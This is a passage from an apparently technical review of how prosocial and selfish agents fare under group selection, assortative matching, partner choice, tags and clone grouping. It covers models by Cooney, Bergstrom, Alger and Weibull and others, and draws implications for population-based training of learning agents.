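The formula for the average score also implies that, however large λ becomes, the average cannot exceed W(1), the score of an all-prosocial group. This doesn't matter in the public goods game, where that group scores highest. But in many tasks a mixed group scores highest, either because a few agents who do something else are useful or because the last few helpers lose more by helping than the group gains. The average then stays below the best possible group score, a shortfall that Cooney and colleagues call the *shadow of lower-level selection*.

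Suppose agents meet in pairs within their group. Helping lowers an agent's own score by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, but when both help, their efforts overlap and each receives 1.5 less. If a fraction g of the group helps, the group's average score is W(g) = 2g − 1.5g².

| Prosocial share of the group | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| One third | 0.50 |
| Two thirds | 0.67 |
| All | 0.50 |

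The best group is two-thirds prosocial. The selfish lead is L(g) = 1 + 1.5g, so L(1) = 2.5, and with θ = 1 prosocial agents survive only if λ is above 5. The average score is 0.25 at λ = 10 and 0.45 at λ = 50, and it approaches 0.50 as λ goes to infinity. In that limit, nearly all groups are one-third prosocial, the only mixed composition that scores the same as an all-prosocial group. Cooney and Mori give a similar case in which groups do best with 75% prosocial members and the population concentrates around 50%.

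Selection among groups does not simply lead to the best group, which is two-thirds prosocial, because such a group does not stay that way. Free-riders multiply in it and in its copies. The groups that are two-thirds prosocial at any late date descend from groups that were almost entirely prosocial for most of their history, and those ancestors multiplied at the rate set by W(1).

One way around the ceiling is for prosocial agents to help less often. If each helps at random two-thirds of the time, a group of only such agents scores 0.67, and a free-rider among them leads by 1.33 instead of 2.5. The threshold falls from 5 to 2. At λ = 10, the average score is 0.53, which is above the ceiling for agents that always help.

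Cooney and colleagues find that requiring even less of prosocial agents can improve the long-run average score. In a game where agents differ in how much effort they exert, greater effort by prosocial agents raises the score of an all-prosocial group but also makes free-riding on them more profitable. Unless group competition is infinitely strong, the effort level that produces the best long-run average is below the level that would be best if everyone complied. It is half that level if selfish agents exert no effort and λ equals θ.

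### When free-riders are useful

Some models produce stable mixtures of prosocial and selfish agents without such loss. *Beneficial laggards*, a 2010 paper on public goods that require a minimum number of contributors, reports that selection at both levels can favour a mixture over the largest possible number of cooperators. In these games, an extra contributor may add little once the group has enough. A population that ends up mixed is therefore weak evidence that group selection has failed. To judge whether it has, one has to compare the population's average score with that of the best possible group.

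*The key role of cheaters in the persistence of cooperation* (Babajanyan, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) describes a stranger case, in which prosocial individuals cannot survive without selfish ones. In its model, each group has a fixed number of places. Individuals reproduce into the free places, selfish ones faster than prosocial ones, and a full group splits in two. At each time step, at most one group dies, with a fixed probability, and groups with relatively few prosocial members are the most likely to die.

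Because the number of group deaths per step does not depend on the number of groups, each group is a tenth as likely to die in a population of 100 groups as in a population of ten. A small population must therefore grow quickly or it will die out. Groups of prosocial individuals fill up slowly and may not split in time. Selfish individuals fill groups faster, which produces more groups and helps the prosocial individuals survive the period when there are few groups. Strengthening the protection that prosocial members give their group did not prevent extinction unless selfish individuals also reproduced faster.

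The effect depends on groups competing for survival. When a group's chance of dying depended only on its own make-up, the survival of prosocial individuals did not correlate with the presence of selfish ones. The effect also depends on the population being able to die out. Population training normally replaces every agent it deletes, so free-riders cannot provide this benefit there. The result could matter in an open system where the number of running agents rises and falls with their success.

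### Contests between groups

In Cooney's original equation, the rate at which a group is copied depends only on its own score. But groups often replace one another after a direct contest, as in a war between tribes or a match between teams. *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection* (Alexiou and Cooney, 2024) models such contests by pairing groups at random and replacing the loser with a copy of the winner. Each group's chance of winning depends on the share of prosocial agents in both groups.

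If that probability rises in direct proportion to the difference in average score, the model reduces to the earlier equation. For other rules, Alexiou and Cooney prove that selfish agents take over when contests are too rare. They support a formula for the exact threshold with simulations but do not prove it. The simulations also suggest that the shadow remains, in that even with extremely frequent contests, the population seems to do no better on average than an all-prosocial group.

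Making contest results more sensitive to scores helps only up to a point, because a group can do no better than win every time. By the same accounting as before, if groups meet at a rate below θL(1), mostly prosocial groups decline even if they never lose to a selfish group.

*Super-additive cooperation* (Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues, 2024) simulated contests between groups under a wide range of conditions to study the evolution of human cooperation. Groups had 24 members, who could give resources to each other, and every gift doubled in value. When partners met only once, competition between groups sustained cooperation only if three conditions held together: few members migrated (8 per generation, not 16), even small differences in resources decided the contests, and members migrated before playing. If members migrated after playing but before the contest, they took the gains from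 cooperation with them, and the cooperative group lost its advantage in the contest.

Cooperation was much more robust when the same partners also met repeatedly, surviving even though differences between groups made up only 4–7% of the total variation in strategies. By comparison, Hamilton's rule requires an assortment of about 0.5 for unconditional help whose benefit is twice its cost. Reciprocity already made cooperation advantageous within a group, so contests were needed only to keep groups from drifting into less cooperative habits.

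### When similar groups compete

The models so far let any group replace any other. In *The cancellation effect at the group level*, Akdeniz and van Veelen (2020) consider groups that compete mainly with their neighbours. Copying and migration make neighbouring groups similar, so a highly prosocial group tends to have highly prosocial neighbours. Replacing one of them makes the population only slightly more prosocial, much as helping a relative achieves little when relatives compete for the same places.

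Their model arranges m groups of n individuals in a ring. At each step, either an individual replaces another member of its group, a group copies itself over another group, or two individuals in neighbouring groups swap places. Prosocial individuals reproduce less often within their group but make the group likelier to copy itself. Under local competition, the copy replaces a neighbouring group. Under global competition, every group is equally likely to disappear, and the groups in between move along the ring to make room. (With a small probability, the copy replaces its own parent in either version.)

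Let r₀ be the relatedness of individuals in the same group and r₁ the relatedness of individuals in neighbouring groups, both measured against the population average. If an individual is as likely to die alone as with its whole group, and there are many groups, then prosocial individuals have the advantage under weak selection when

global competition: b/c > (1 − r₀)/r₀

local competition: b/c > (1 − r₀)/(r₀ − r₁)

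Here b affects only the copying of groups and c affects only reproduction within them, so these ratios are not comparable with Traulsen and Nowak's. With r₀ = 0.5, the threshold under global competition is 1. Under local competition it is 2.5 if r₁ is 0.3 and 5 if r₁ is 0.4. It rises without limit as r₁ approaches r₀, where a prosocial group gains nothing from being prosocial.

In the full model, r₀ differs between the two rules. Local competition makes group members more closely related, which offsets part of the damage. But Akdeniz and van Veelen prove that it never offsets all of it when there are more than three groups, so the threshold is always higher under local competition.

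The gap is largest at intermediate migration rates and disappears at both extremes. With almost no migration, every group consists of a single type. Replacing a neighbour of the same type changes nothing, so only copying between prosocial and selfish groups matters. Local competition slows this copying but doesn't change which type is more likely to take over. With extremely high migration, neighbouring groups are no more alike than distant ones, so local competition makes no difference. Under both rules, larger groups and more migration raise the threshold, while more groups lower it.

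### The same quantities in a training run

*Group size* in these models is the number of agents among which individuals are copied, which can differ from the number of players in an episode. If a process draws five players for each episode but copies agents across the whole population of 50, its group size is 50 and its *number of groups* is one, no matter how many episodes run in parallel. The condition B/c > 1 + (n − 1)/(m − 1) then has no solution, because there is no other group to replace. To get selection between whole groups, a designer has to divide the population into lasting sub-populations and sometimes overwrite one with a copy of another.

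Prosocial agents do better in many small sub-populations than in a few large ones, as the two ways of dividing 50 agents showed. Small groups are a disadvantage when agents also need to learn from a variety of partners, since an agent in a group of five meets only four others.

*Migration* is any transfer of a single agent, or of its weights, from one sub-population to another. In the models, migrants are a random sample. A training process that exports its highest-scoring agents would do more harm than random migration. In the five-player game, a lone free-rider outscores even the members of all-prosocial groups, so the process would export it to the other groups.

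The *rate of group replacement* is the number of times the process copies whole groups for each round of copying within them. If both kinds of copying favour higher scores by the same exponential rule, and one round of group copying follows every k rounds of individual copying, then λ is 1/k. With B = 3, c = 1 and groups evenly spread at the start, λ must exceed 0.5, so the process has to copy groups more often than once every two individual rounds. Copying them after every round would give a long-run average score of 1, half the maximum. A designer can also raise λ by making group copying depend more steeply on scores, or individual copying less steeply. Reinforcement learning from an agent's own reward counteracts these measures because it also makes groups more selfish between group copies.

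The cancellation effect depends on how the group to overwrite is chosen. If groups can overwrite only adjacent sub-populations on a ring, or only teams with a similar rating, good groups end up competing with other good groups. Choosing the group to overwrite at random from the whole population avoids this.

Copying whole groups frequently may take too much compute or destroy too much variety. Some assortment within groups can compensate for less frequent copying. Cooney and colleagues calculate that if agents meet their own type with probability r and a random group member otherwise, the benefit must be more than 1 + (1 − r)θ/(λ + θr) times the cost. With θ = 1, this threshold is 3.5 for group competition alone (λ = 0.4), 5 for assortment alone (r = 0.2), and about 2.3 for both together. Prosocial agents with B = 3 and c = 1 therefore survive under the combination but not under either mechanism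 alone.

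## Assortative matching and the problem of false signals

Prosocial agents can persist without competition between groups if they interact with one another often enough. Several methods can arrange this without relying on common descent, but all of them require telling prosocial agents from selfish ones. A selfish agent that passes as prosocial gets prosocial partners without helping them in return, so the protection depends on how reliable the evidence used to match agents is.

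### The index of assortativity

In *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Bergstrom (2001) studied agents that meet in pairs and either always cooperate or always defect. His *index of assortativity*, which is r applied to pairs, is the chance that a cooperator's partner cooperates minus the chance that a defector's partner cooperates.

Let h be the chance that a prosocial agent's partner is prosocial, s the same chance for a selfish agent, and p the prosocial share of the population. Then r = h − s. Every mixed pair contains one agent of each type, so counting the mixed pairs from either side must give the same number, which means p(1 − h) = (1 − p)s. Solving the two equations gives

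h = r + (1 − r)p

s = (1 − r)p

In the *donation game*, a helper loses c and its partner gains b, none of which returns to the helper. If prosocial agents meet a prosocial partner with probability h and selfish agents do so with probability s, their average scores are bh − c and bs. The difference is br − c, where r = h − s, so prosocial agents become more common when r > c/b, which is Hamilton's rule again.

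With b = 3 and c = 1, r has to exceed one third for prosocial agents to increase. Suppose half the population is prosocial. At r = 0.30, 65% of prosocial agents have a prosocial partner, compared with 35% of selfish agents. Prosocial agents score 0.95 on average and selfish agents score 1.05, so prosocial agents decline. At r = 0.35, the percentages are 67.5% and 32.5%, the scores are 1.025 and 0.975, and prosocial agents increase. Their lead of 0.05 is the same whatever share of the population is prosocial. If each round of copying multiplies the ratio of prosocial to selfish agents by e^0.05, prosocial agents need 88 rounds to go from 10% of the population to 90%. With perfect sorting, the lead is 2, the ratio is multiplied by e^2 each round, and three rounds are enough.

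When the cost of helping depends on what the partner does, r can have two thresholds. Suppose a helper with a selfish partner loses 3 instead of 1, perhaps because a joint task fails. The conditions derived in *Assortativity evolving from social dilemmas* (Nax and Rigos, 2015) imply that an all-prosocial population still resists selfish newcomers if r is above one third, but a few prosocial agents can spread among selfish ones only if r is above 0.6.

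In 1982, the population geneticists Ilan Eshel and Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza distinguished two origins of assortment. Assortment is *structural* when different types live in different surroundings, for instance because offspring stay near their parents, and *selective* when an agent observes several candidates and picks one. The usual model with a constant r, in which an agent meets its own type with probability r and a random agent otherwise, describes the structural kind. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Hauert (2025), in *Positive and negative selective assortment*, point out that this model is flawed because the chance of meeting one's own type stays at r or above even for the only prosocial agent in a population, which has no others of its type to meet.

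The partners don't have to be related, or even share the same gene for helping. Fletcher and Doebeli imagine bacteria in which either of two genes can switch on production of a shared enzyme. A carrier of one gene gains as much from a neighbour with the other gene as from a neighbour with the same one. A procedure for matching trained agents should therefore compare their behaviour rather than their weights, since two agents with very different weights may both help.

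### Preferences that assortment favours

So far each agent has had a fixed behaviour. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, asked what happens when agents choose their behaviour and selection acts on their preferences. Each agent maximises a utility function of its own, while the game's payoffs determine how well its type reproduces. Let π(x, y) be the payoff from playing x against a partner that plays y. Alger and Weibull found that selection favours agents that behave as if they maximised

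u(x, y) = (1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x)

with κ equal to r. The payoff π(x, y) is what the agent actually gets, and π(x, x) is what it would get if its partner acted the same way. The weight κ is the agent's *degree of morality*. An agent with κ = 0 is purely selfish. An agent with κ = 1 always does what would be best if everyone did it, which Alger and Weibull compare to Kant's categorical imperative.

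Suppose nearly everyone plays y and a rare mutant plays x. The mutant meets another mutant with probability r and a resident otherwise, so its average score is (1 − r)π(x, y) + rπ(x, x). This is the utility function with κ = r. Residents who maximise it are already playing the best strategy available to any rare mutant, so no mutant can outscore them.

Suppose an effort of x lowers an agent's score by x²/2 and raises its partner's by 2x, and let r be 0.5. Residents with κ = 0.5 choose an effort of 1 and score 1.5. A rare selfish mutant makes no effort. Half the time it meets a resident and receives 2, and otherwise it meets another selfish mutant and receives nothing, so it averages 1. A rare mutant with κ = 1 makes an effort of 2 and also averages 1, because half its partners give back less than it gives them. If all agents made an effort of 2, each would score 2, so partial assortment achieves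 only part of the possible gain.

These preferences differ from altruism, in which an agent gives weight to its partner's payoff. Consider a task that pays each agent 2 if both help, nothing if neither does, and −1 to a lone helper, whose partner gets nothing. An altruist that expects its partner not to help won't help either, since helping alone benefits neither agent. An agent with κ above one third helps anyway, because it also counts the 2 it would receive if its partner did the same.

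In Alger and Weibull's model, agents don't know each other's preferences and can't influence whom they meet, which rules out both partner choice and mimicry. The model also takes the degree of assortment, r, as given. *Evolution of preferences in structured populations* (Alger, Weibull and Lehmann, 2019) instead derives assortment from group size and migration. When payoffs have only a small effect on fitness, the favoured utility function generally includes a further term for the payoffs of other group members. The weight on this term can be negative, which amounts to spite, because neighbours also compete with one another. A high enough risk of conflict between groups makes the weight positive.

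### Sorting by a central matchmaker

A central matchmaker needs a record of each agent's behaviour so that it can group similar agents, as Wang and colleagues did when they ranked agents by cooperativeness in Cleanup and Harvest. Records contain errors, and even moderate error rates can undo the protection that grouping gives prosocial agents.

Bergstrom modelled this with imperfect labels, in a version that Sobkowicz (2003), in *Comments on Evolution of Cooperation*, sets out in detail. A fraction α of prosocial agents and a fraction β of selfish agents carry the correct label, and agents meet only partners with the same label as their own. Let L = αp + (1 − β)(1 − p) be the share of all agents with a prosocial label. The index then simplifies to

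r = (α + β − 1)² × p(1 − p)/[L(1 − L)]

The value of r is the square of the correlation between an agent's type and its label. If 80% of each type are labelled correctly, r is 0.36 when half the population is prosocial, but only 0.17 when 10% or 90% is. It approaches zero as either type becomes very rare, because most agents with the rare type's label are then mislabelled members of the common type. When selfish agents are very rare, they therefore meet mostly prosocial partners whichever label they have.

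With b = 3 and c = 1, r exceeds one third only while the prosocial share is between one third and two thirds. Prosocial agents therefore die out if they start below one third of the population, and settle at two thirds if they start above it.

| Type | With a prosocial label | With a selfish label | All agents of the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 1.67 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Selfish | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

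The two types do equally well overall, but the highest scorers are selfish agents with a prosocial label. If the process copies the ability to earn that label, that ability spreads among selfish agents. If the share of selfish agents that pass as prosocial rises only from 20% to 23%, r peaks at 0.325 and prosocial agents decline from every starting share.

To fake a good record, an agent has to help whenever the matchmaker is measuring. If only one episode in ten counts towards the record, an agent that helps only in those episodes gets the same partners as a prosocial agent while helping only a tenth as often. If every episode counts, it has to help in all of them. Even then, an agent that turns selfish keeps its prosocial partners until its record reflects the change, which takes longer when the record is averaged over a longer period. If copies inherit their parent's record, a selfish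 mutant of a prosocial parent also starts out with a good record.

### Letting agents choose their partners

With partner choice, the agents sort themselves. In a donation game everyone prefers a prosocial partner, including selfish agents, but prosocial agents can protect themselves by refusing selfish partners. If prosocial agents recognise each other perfectly and a game requires both sides' consent, they pair only with each other, selfish agents are left with selfish partners, and r is 1.

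Perfect recognition is not enough if agents see only a few candidates. In the model of Izquierdo and colleagues, an agent observes k random candidates and picks one of its own type if it can. A prosocial agent fails to find a prosocial partner with probability (1 − p)^k, and a selfish agent ends up with a prosocial partner only if all k candidates are prosocial, which has probability p^k. The index is therefore

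r = 1 − (1 − p)^k − p^k

For b = 3 and c = 1, prosocial agents gain when their share is between 21% and 79% if k is 2, and between 4% and 96% if k is 10. But no value of k makes an all-prosocial population stable, because the first selfish agent to enter it has only prosocial candidates to choose from.

The model's assumption that selfish agents look for selfish partners also favors assortment. If they looked for prosocial partners and no agent could refuse a partner, both types would find a prosocial partner with the same probability, and r would be zero.

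Agents that choose their own partners need to know how candidates have treated others. Their information is usually poorer than a matchmaker's, and there are more ways to manipulate it. A selfish agent can behave well in front of possible partners and exploit agents that cannot warn others. It can also build a good history and then defect in its last few games.

### Partner choice among reinforcement learners

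In 2020 Nicolas Anastassacos, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi showed that reinforcement learners can develop a strategy resembling tit-for-tat (copying a partner's previous move) when they can select partners, and that this helps maintain cooperation. *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren and Zeng, 2024) extended partner choice to a large population with fixed neighbourhoods.

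In the experiment, 900 learning agents occupy a square grid, each with four neighbours. In every round, each agent uses one neural network to decide which neighbours to play with and another to decide whether to cooperate. Two neighbours play only if both choose to. If both cooperate, each gets 1. A defector gets slightly more than 1 against a cooperator, and every other outcome gives 0. The networks receive the moves of the last four rounds as input.

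When the payoff for defecting against a cooperator was 1.2, 98% of agents ended up cooperating if they could choose partners, compared with 18% if they learned only whether to cooperate. The advantage of partner choice depended heavily on this payoff. At 1.1, 99% cooperated even without partner choice, while at 1.26 only 29% cooperated even when they could choose partners.

The drop at 1.26 coincided with weaker discrimination between cooperators and defectors. At a temptation of 1.2, neighbours were willing to play with cooperators 90% of the time and with defectors 55% of the time. At 1.26, the figures were 85% and 80%. Memory also mattered, as agents that saw only the latest round reached 64% cooperation at 1.2 but only 19% at 1.22.

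Several features of the design made sorting easier than it would be elsewhere. An agent had to make the same move towards all its partners in a round, so it couldn't cooperate with some neighbours to protect its reputation while exploiting others. Every agent saw its neighbours' true moves. The learning signal also included the population's average payoff for the move the agent had not made, which agents couldn't have learned from their own games. And cooperators lost nothing by being exploited, since they got 0 whether they played a defector or refused to play. The experiment therefore shows that learners can come to prefer cooperators, but it doesn't test whether this preference protects agents that lose payoff by helping the wrong partner.

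### Selfish agents that nobody will play with

In the donation game with perfect recognition, a selfish agent scores 0 because every prosocial agent refuses it as a partner, while prosocial agents score b − c, or 2. Population training then replaces the selfish agent with a copy of a higher scorer. This works only if an agent earns more from a game with a prosocial partner than it could earn alone. If it could earn 2.5 by gathering apples alone, exclusion would not punish it.

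The rules for scoring and replacing agents can also protect excluded agents by accident. If fitness is the average score per game played, a selfish agent that exploits one partner and never plays again keeps an average of 3, the highest in the population. If an agent can't be replaced until it completes a minimum number of steps, an agent that nobody plays with may never become eligible for replacement. Counting a round without a partner as a round with a score of 0 solves both problems.

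Exclusion works differently when agents learn instead of being replaced. When the temptation was 1.2 in Ren and Zeng's population, defectors averaged 1.41 and cooperators averaged 3.52 out of a possible 4. Many defectors next to cooperative clusters switched to cooperation, and the clusters grew. When the temptation was 1.26, defectors averaged only 0.31 and cooperators 2.34, yet most agents still defected. An agent surrounded by defectors scores 0 whether it cooperates or defects, so learning from its own rewards gives it little reason to switch. Copying from the whole population could instead replace it with a cooperator.

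Errors have the same consequences for prosocial agents. A prosocial agent with a bad label scores 0 in the table above, less than any selfish agent, so the copying step will remove it first.

### Green beards and tags

Agents can also recognise each other by a visible mark instead of by their history. In 1964, W. D. Hamilton imagined a gene that gives its carriers a conspicuous feature and makes them recognise and help others who have it. Such a gene could spread even if its carriers shared no other genes. Richard Dawkins later illustrated the idea with a green beard, and such genes are now called green-beard genes. In population training, the mark, or *tag*, could be a colour, an opening move or a message.

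Agents can check a tag on sight, without any record of past behaviour, but a tag is also the easiest evidence to fake. Any mutation or learning step that produces the tag without the helping behaviour creates a selfish agent that tagged helpers can't distinguish from other helpers.

Suppose every agent in a population carries a tag and helps any partner with the same tag, where helping gives the partner b = 3 and costs the helper c = 1. Each agent then scores 2. An untagged selfish agent gets no help and scores 0, so it cannot spread. A selfish agent that carries the tag, a fake, scores 3. If a fraction q of tagged agents are fakes, helpers score 3(1 − q) − 1 and fakes score 3(1 − q), so fakes always score higher by c, however common they are. If each round of copying multiplies the ratio of fakes to helpers by e, fakes go from 1% of the population to 99% in a little over nine rounds.

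In 2001, Rick Riolo, Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod published a well-known simulation that seemed to show that tags could work anyway. Each agent had a numerical tag and a numerical tolerance, and helped any partner whose tag differed from its own by no more than that tolerance. Agents met at random, remembered nobody and had no way to return a favour, yet they helped in about three quarters of encounters under the main settings.

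Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt replied that the model had no real free-riders. The lowest possible tolerance was zero, so an agent always had to help a partner with an identical tag, and identical tags were common because copies inherited their parent's tag. When Roberts and Sherratt allowed agents that never help anyone, cooperation collapsed. The original result depended on a link between tag and behaviour that mutation could not break.

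In trained agents, nothing guarantees such a link. *The evolution of mutualism with modifiers* models what happens without one, using two species that can help each other. If assortment depends only on the gene that produces the helping, selection always favours genes elsewhere that suppress the helping, and cooperation is temporary. If assortment covers the whole genome, some helping can persist once assortment exceeds c/b, because carriers of a suppressor then tend to meet other carriers and receive less help. Grouping copies of the same agent likewise makes carriers meet each other.

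A designer who has to use tags can make them harder to fake by tying them to helping. If agents recognise each other by a first-round contribution that lowers their own reward, a selfish agent has to make that contribution too. It can still stop contributing afterwards. To deter this, the agent must lose more reward from the first contribution than it gains by exploiting its partner for the rest of the episode.

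### Whether assortment itself lasts

If the degree of assortment can also evolve, the two types have opposite interests. More assortment gives prosocial agents better partners and selfish agents worse ones.

Jonathan Newton showed in 2017 that the preferences Alger and Weibull identified lose their stability when assortment evolves. The effort game illustrates why. Residents with κ = r = 0.5 score 1.5. A mutant scores 2 if it meets only its own kind and makes an effort of 2. A rare mutant that makes no effort and mixes at random also scores 2, because nearly all its partners are residents, who each give it 2. Both mutants can invade, although neither could if r were fixed at 0.5 for everyone.

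Nax and Rigos let a population vote on r, the level of assortment. Agents tend to vote for more assortment if they did well with a partner of their own type, and for less if they did well in a mixed pair. In most of the games they studied, the stable outcomes were full assortment or none.

In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a population ends up with either full assortment and cooperation or neither. In mixed pairs the votes cancel, because the exploited agent votes for more assortment and the exploiter for less. Pairs of prosocial agents mostly vote for more, and pairs of selfish agents mostly for less. Assortment (r) therefore rises when prosocial agents are in the majority, while their share rises when r is above one third. A population that starts at r = 0.4 with 60% prosocial agents moves towards full assortment and full cooperation, while one that starts at r = 0.3 with 40% loses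 both assortment and cooperation.

Partner choice can also undermine itself by making selfish agents rare. Suppose checking a candidate lowers an agent's score by 0.1, and refusing to help a selfish one avoids a loss of 1. Checking then improves an agent's average score only while more than a tenth of candidates are selfish. Once selfish agents are rarer than that, prosocial agents that help without checking outscore those that check, and as they spread, selfish agents can return more easily. A central matchmaker avoids this problem because its checks don't lower the agents' scores, and selection among the agents cannot remove those checks.

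## Clones, shared weights and relatedness

A training process can record which agent each copy came from. A designer can then group copies of the same agent without observing their behaviour or relying on a tag. A selfish agent can appear in a group of prosocial copies only if mutation or learning changes one of them.

### The population average as the baseline

Copying makes agents similar, but similarity alone doesn't make helping spread. The population has a fixed number of places, so if help leads to an extra copy of a partner, that copy displaces another agent. Helping spreads only if the partner is more likely than the displaced agent to be a helper.

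Scott and Wild (2023), in *How to make an inclusive-fitness model*, build this comparison into the definition of relatedness. For agents that copy exactly, their formula becomes

r = (R₁ − R₂)/(1 − R₂)

where R₁ is the chance that the partner is of the helper's type and R₂ is the same chance for the displaced agent. Suppose 60% of an agent's co-players are its copies, compared with 20% of the whole population. If the displaced agent is a random member of the population, r is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. If the agent's type then spreads to 60% of the population, r falls to zero, although its co-players are as similar to it as before. If every agent is the same copy, the formula gives 0/0. Relatedness is then undefined, and selection has no variation to act on.

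Population training tends towards this last case. Jaderberg and colleagues drew the family trees of two of their populations, and in each, all the final agents descended from a single initial agent. Common ancestry therefore doesn't protect prosocial agents by itself. The population also needs lineages that differ in how much they help, and the designer has to keep those lineages in different groups.

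### A test with evolved robots

In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) simulated small wheeled robots that pushed food items to a white wall. A neural network with 33 connection weights, each set by one gene, controlled each robot. Two of its outputs drove the wheels, and the third determined whether the robot kept or shared the items it delivered. Keeping an item earned the robot *c* points. Sharing it earned the robot nothing and gave the other seven members of its group *b* points to split equally.

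Each population had 200 groups of eight robots. After ten one-minute trials, a robot's chance of passing on its genes was proportional to its own score, and all 1,600 robots competed for places in the next generation. The team set relatedness by choosing random founders and cloning them in different proportions.

| Clones in each group of eight | Average share of a robot's partners that are its clones |
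|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 3, 3 and 2 of three founders | 0.25 |
| 6, 1 and 1 of three founders | 0.54 |
| 7 and 1 of two founders | 0.75 |
| 8 of one founder | 1 |

In the third row, for example, six robots each have five clones among their seven partners and the other two have none, so the average share of clones among a robot's partners is 30/56. This share is almost exactly r, because the founders were no more alike than random members of the population and a robot's clones made up less than half a percent of the population. The robots could not single out their clones for help, because sharing always benefited the whole group.

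Waibel and colleagues combined the five levels of relatedness with five values of c/b and ran each of the 25 combinations 20 times for 500 generations each. The robots began with random genes and initially shared about half their items. Sharing rose to a high level whenever r was above c/b and fell to a low level whenever r was below it. Mutation kept sharing from reaching exactly 100% or 0%. At the smallest ratio, 0.01, robots shared heavily at every positive level of relatedness but hardly at all when their partners were unrelated.

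Selection should favour neither behaviour when r equals c/b. The average level of sharing there did not differ significantly from the initial 50%, but the 20 repetitions diverged. Their variance was 0.204 of the largest possible, compared with less than 0.02 where r was clearly above or below c/b.

Hamilton's rule held even though the robots violated some of the assumptions behind its simplest derivations. When the team changed one gene at a time, more than 40% of the changes altered a robot's foraging performance by over a quarter. In about 59% of cases, the effect of a change also depended on a second gene. But each shared item was worth the same no matter how many others the group shared, so the experiment doesn't test the rule for tasks with thresholds or diminishing returns.

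### Clone pairs and random pairs

Waibel and colleagues' robots shared by switching one output. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, André and Nolfi (2016) studied help that takes more skill. Their simulated robots foraged in pairs and occasionally got stuck. A robot could free its partner five times faster than the partner would get free alone, but had to stop foraging to do so. Each robot's fitness depended only on the food it gathered itself.

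Each of the 100 robots in a population foraged with random partners in one condition and with a clone in the other. After 500 generations in ten separate populations, the researchers measured how readily the best robots freed a stuck partner, and compared this with a control in which the partner was invisible, so any help was accidental.

| Partner during evolution | Helping rate, partner visible | Helping rate, partner invisible |
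|---|---|---|
| Random robot | 0.006 | 0.042 |
| Clone | 0.151 | 0.039 |

Robots from random pairs helped less often than chance would predict because they steered away from stuck partners, which they might otherwise have collided with. Robots from clone pairs sought partners out and gathered more food on average.

André and Nolfi then gave robots in random pairs a memory of how often their partner had helped them. Reciprocity did not evolve in 2,000 generations, although the researchers could breed reciprocating robots by rewarding reciprocity directly. The reciprocator most similar to a selfish robot differed from it in 15 places in the network. Early mutants that helped conditionally did so clumsily, and hardly any partner reciprocated. Among clones, even a small improvement in helping benefits a robot immediately, because its partner has the same improvement.

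Grouping protects prosocial agents only while it lasts. When André and Nolfi started ten populations with robots bred to help unconditionally and paired the robots at random, helping declined rapidly.

### Writing relatedness into the reward

In both robot studies, the robots were scored on their own food or points, and sharing or rescuing emerged because selection copied the robots whose clones helped them. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, 2025) instead puts relatedness into the reward that agents learn from. Each agent has a genotype, a list of numbers that affects only its reward. The similarity h of two agents is the fraction of positions at which their lists match. An agent's *inclusive reward* is its own payoff plus every other agent's payoff multiplied by h.

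Their example is a prisoner's dilemma between agents with genotypes 1111 and 1110, so h is 3/4. If cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, the rewards are as follows.

| Own move | Partner's move | Own payoff | Partner's payoff | Inclusive reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 2 | 2 | 3.50 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 3 | −1 | 2.25 |
| Cooperate | Defect | −1 | 3 | 1.25 |
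| Defect | Defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cooperating now raises an agent's reward by 1.25 whatever its partner does. The gain is hb − c, so cooperating is better whenever h exceeds c/b.

The first experiment connected 64 learning agents, one for each possible genotype of six genes with two variants. Every agent played every other agent and learned a separate behaviour for each. Agents could tell their opponents apart but could not see their genotypes. They learned to cooperate with opponents whose similarity to them exceeded c/b and to defect against the rest. At c/b = 0.4, for example, an agent should cooperate with the 41 others that share at least three of its six genes. Without the inclusive reward, all agents defected.

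In the second experiment, agents had to treat all their opponents alike. The network had eight communities of eight agents, with one genotype per community, and each agent had about nine connections on average. The researchers varied how likely connections between communities were relative to connections within them. If connections between communities are a tenth as likely, an agent's average similarity to its opponents is about 0.75, and cooperation should be the better choice once b/c exceeds about 1.3. If both kinds of connection are equally likely, average similarity is about 0.49 and the threshold is about 2. As predicted, agents cooperated more when more of their connections were within their community and when b/c was higher, although some cooperated even without the inclusive reward.

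The similarity h differs from evolutionary relatedness because it ignores the population average. Two random agents in the first experiment share half their genes, so a partner with h = 0.5 has a relatedness of zero. With b = 3 and c = 1, the inclusive reward still makes an agent help that partner. Copying these agents according to their own payoffs would favour any mutant whose reward left out such partners. The inclusive reward therefore keeps agents from learning not to help, but it does not protect helping against such copying. Neither experiment included copying, though Rosseau and colleagues plan to add reproduction and mutation in a survival game.

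One advantage of the method over fixed teams is that alliances can overlap. Suppose agents cooperate only if they share more than 50% of their genes. If type A shares 60% with each of types B and C, which share only 20% with each other, A can cooperate with both while B and C fight. A designer can also define relatedness without genes. *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) bases it on agents' tasks and goals, and replaces reproductive success with productivity.

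### When relatives compete for the same places

Relatives can also end up together without deliberate grouping because offspring stay near their parents, which biologists call *limited dispersal*. In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024) simulated up to 2,500 agents that foraged on a grid, reproduced when they had enough energy and died when they ran out. Agents did not learn during their lives, and no score rewarded them for feeding others. Parents still evolved to feed their young, and they fed them more in runs where feeding extended an infant's life more. This relationship explained about a quarter of the variation in feeding (on a logarithmic scale).

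Placing newborns at random locations weakened the relationship more than removing agents' ability to recognise their own offspring. Staying near relatives therefore mattered more than recognising them.

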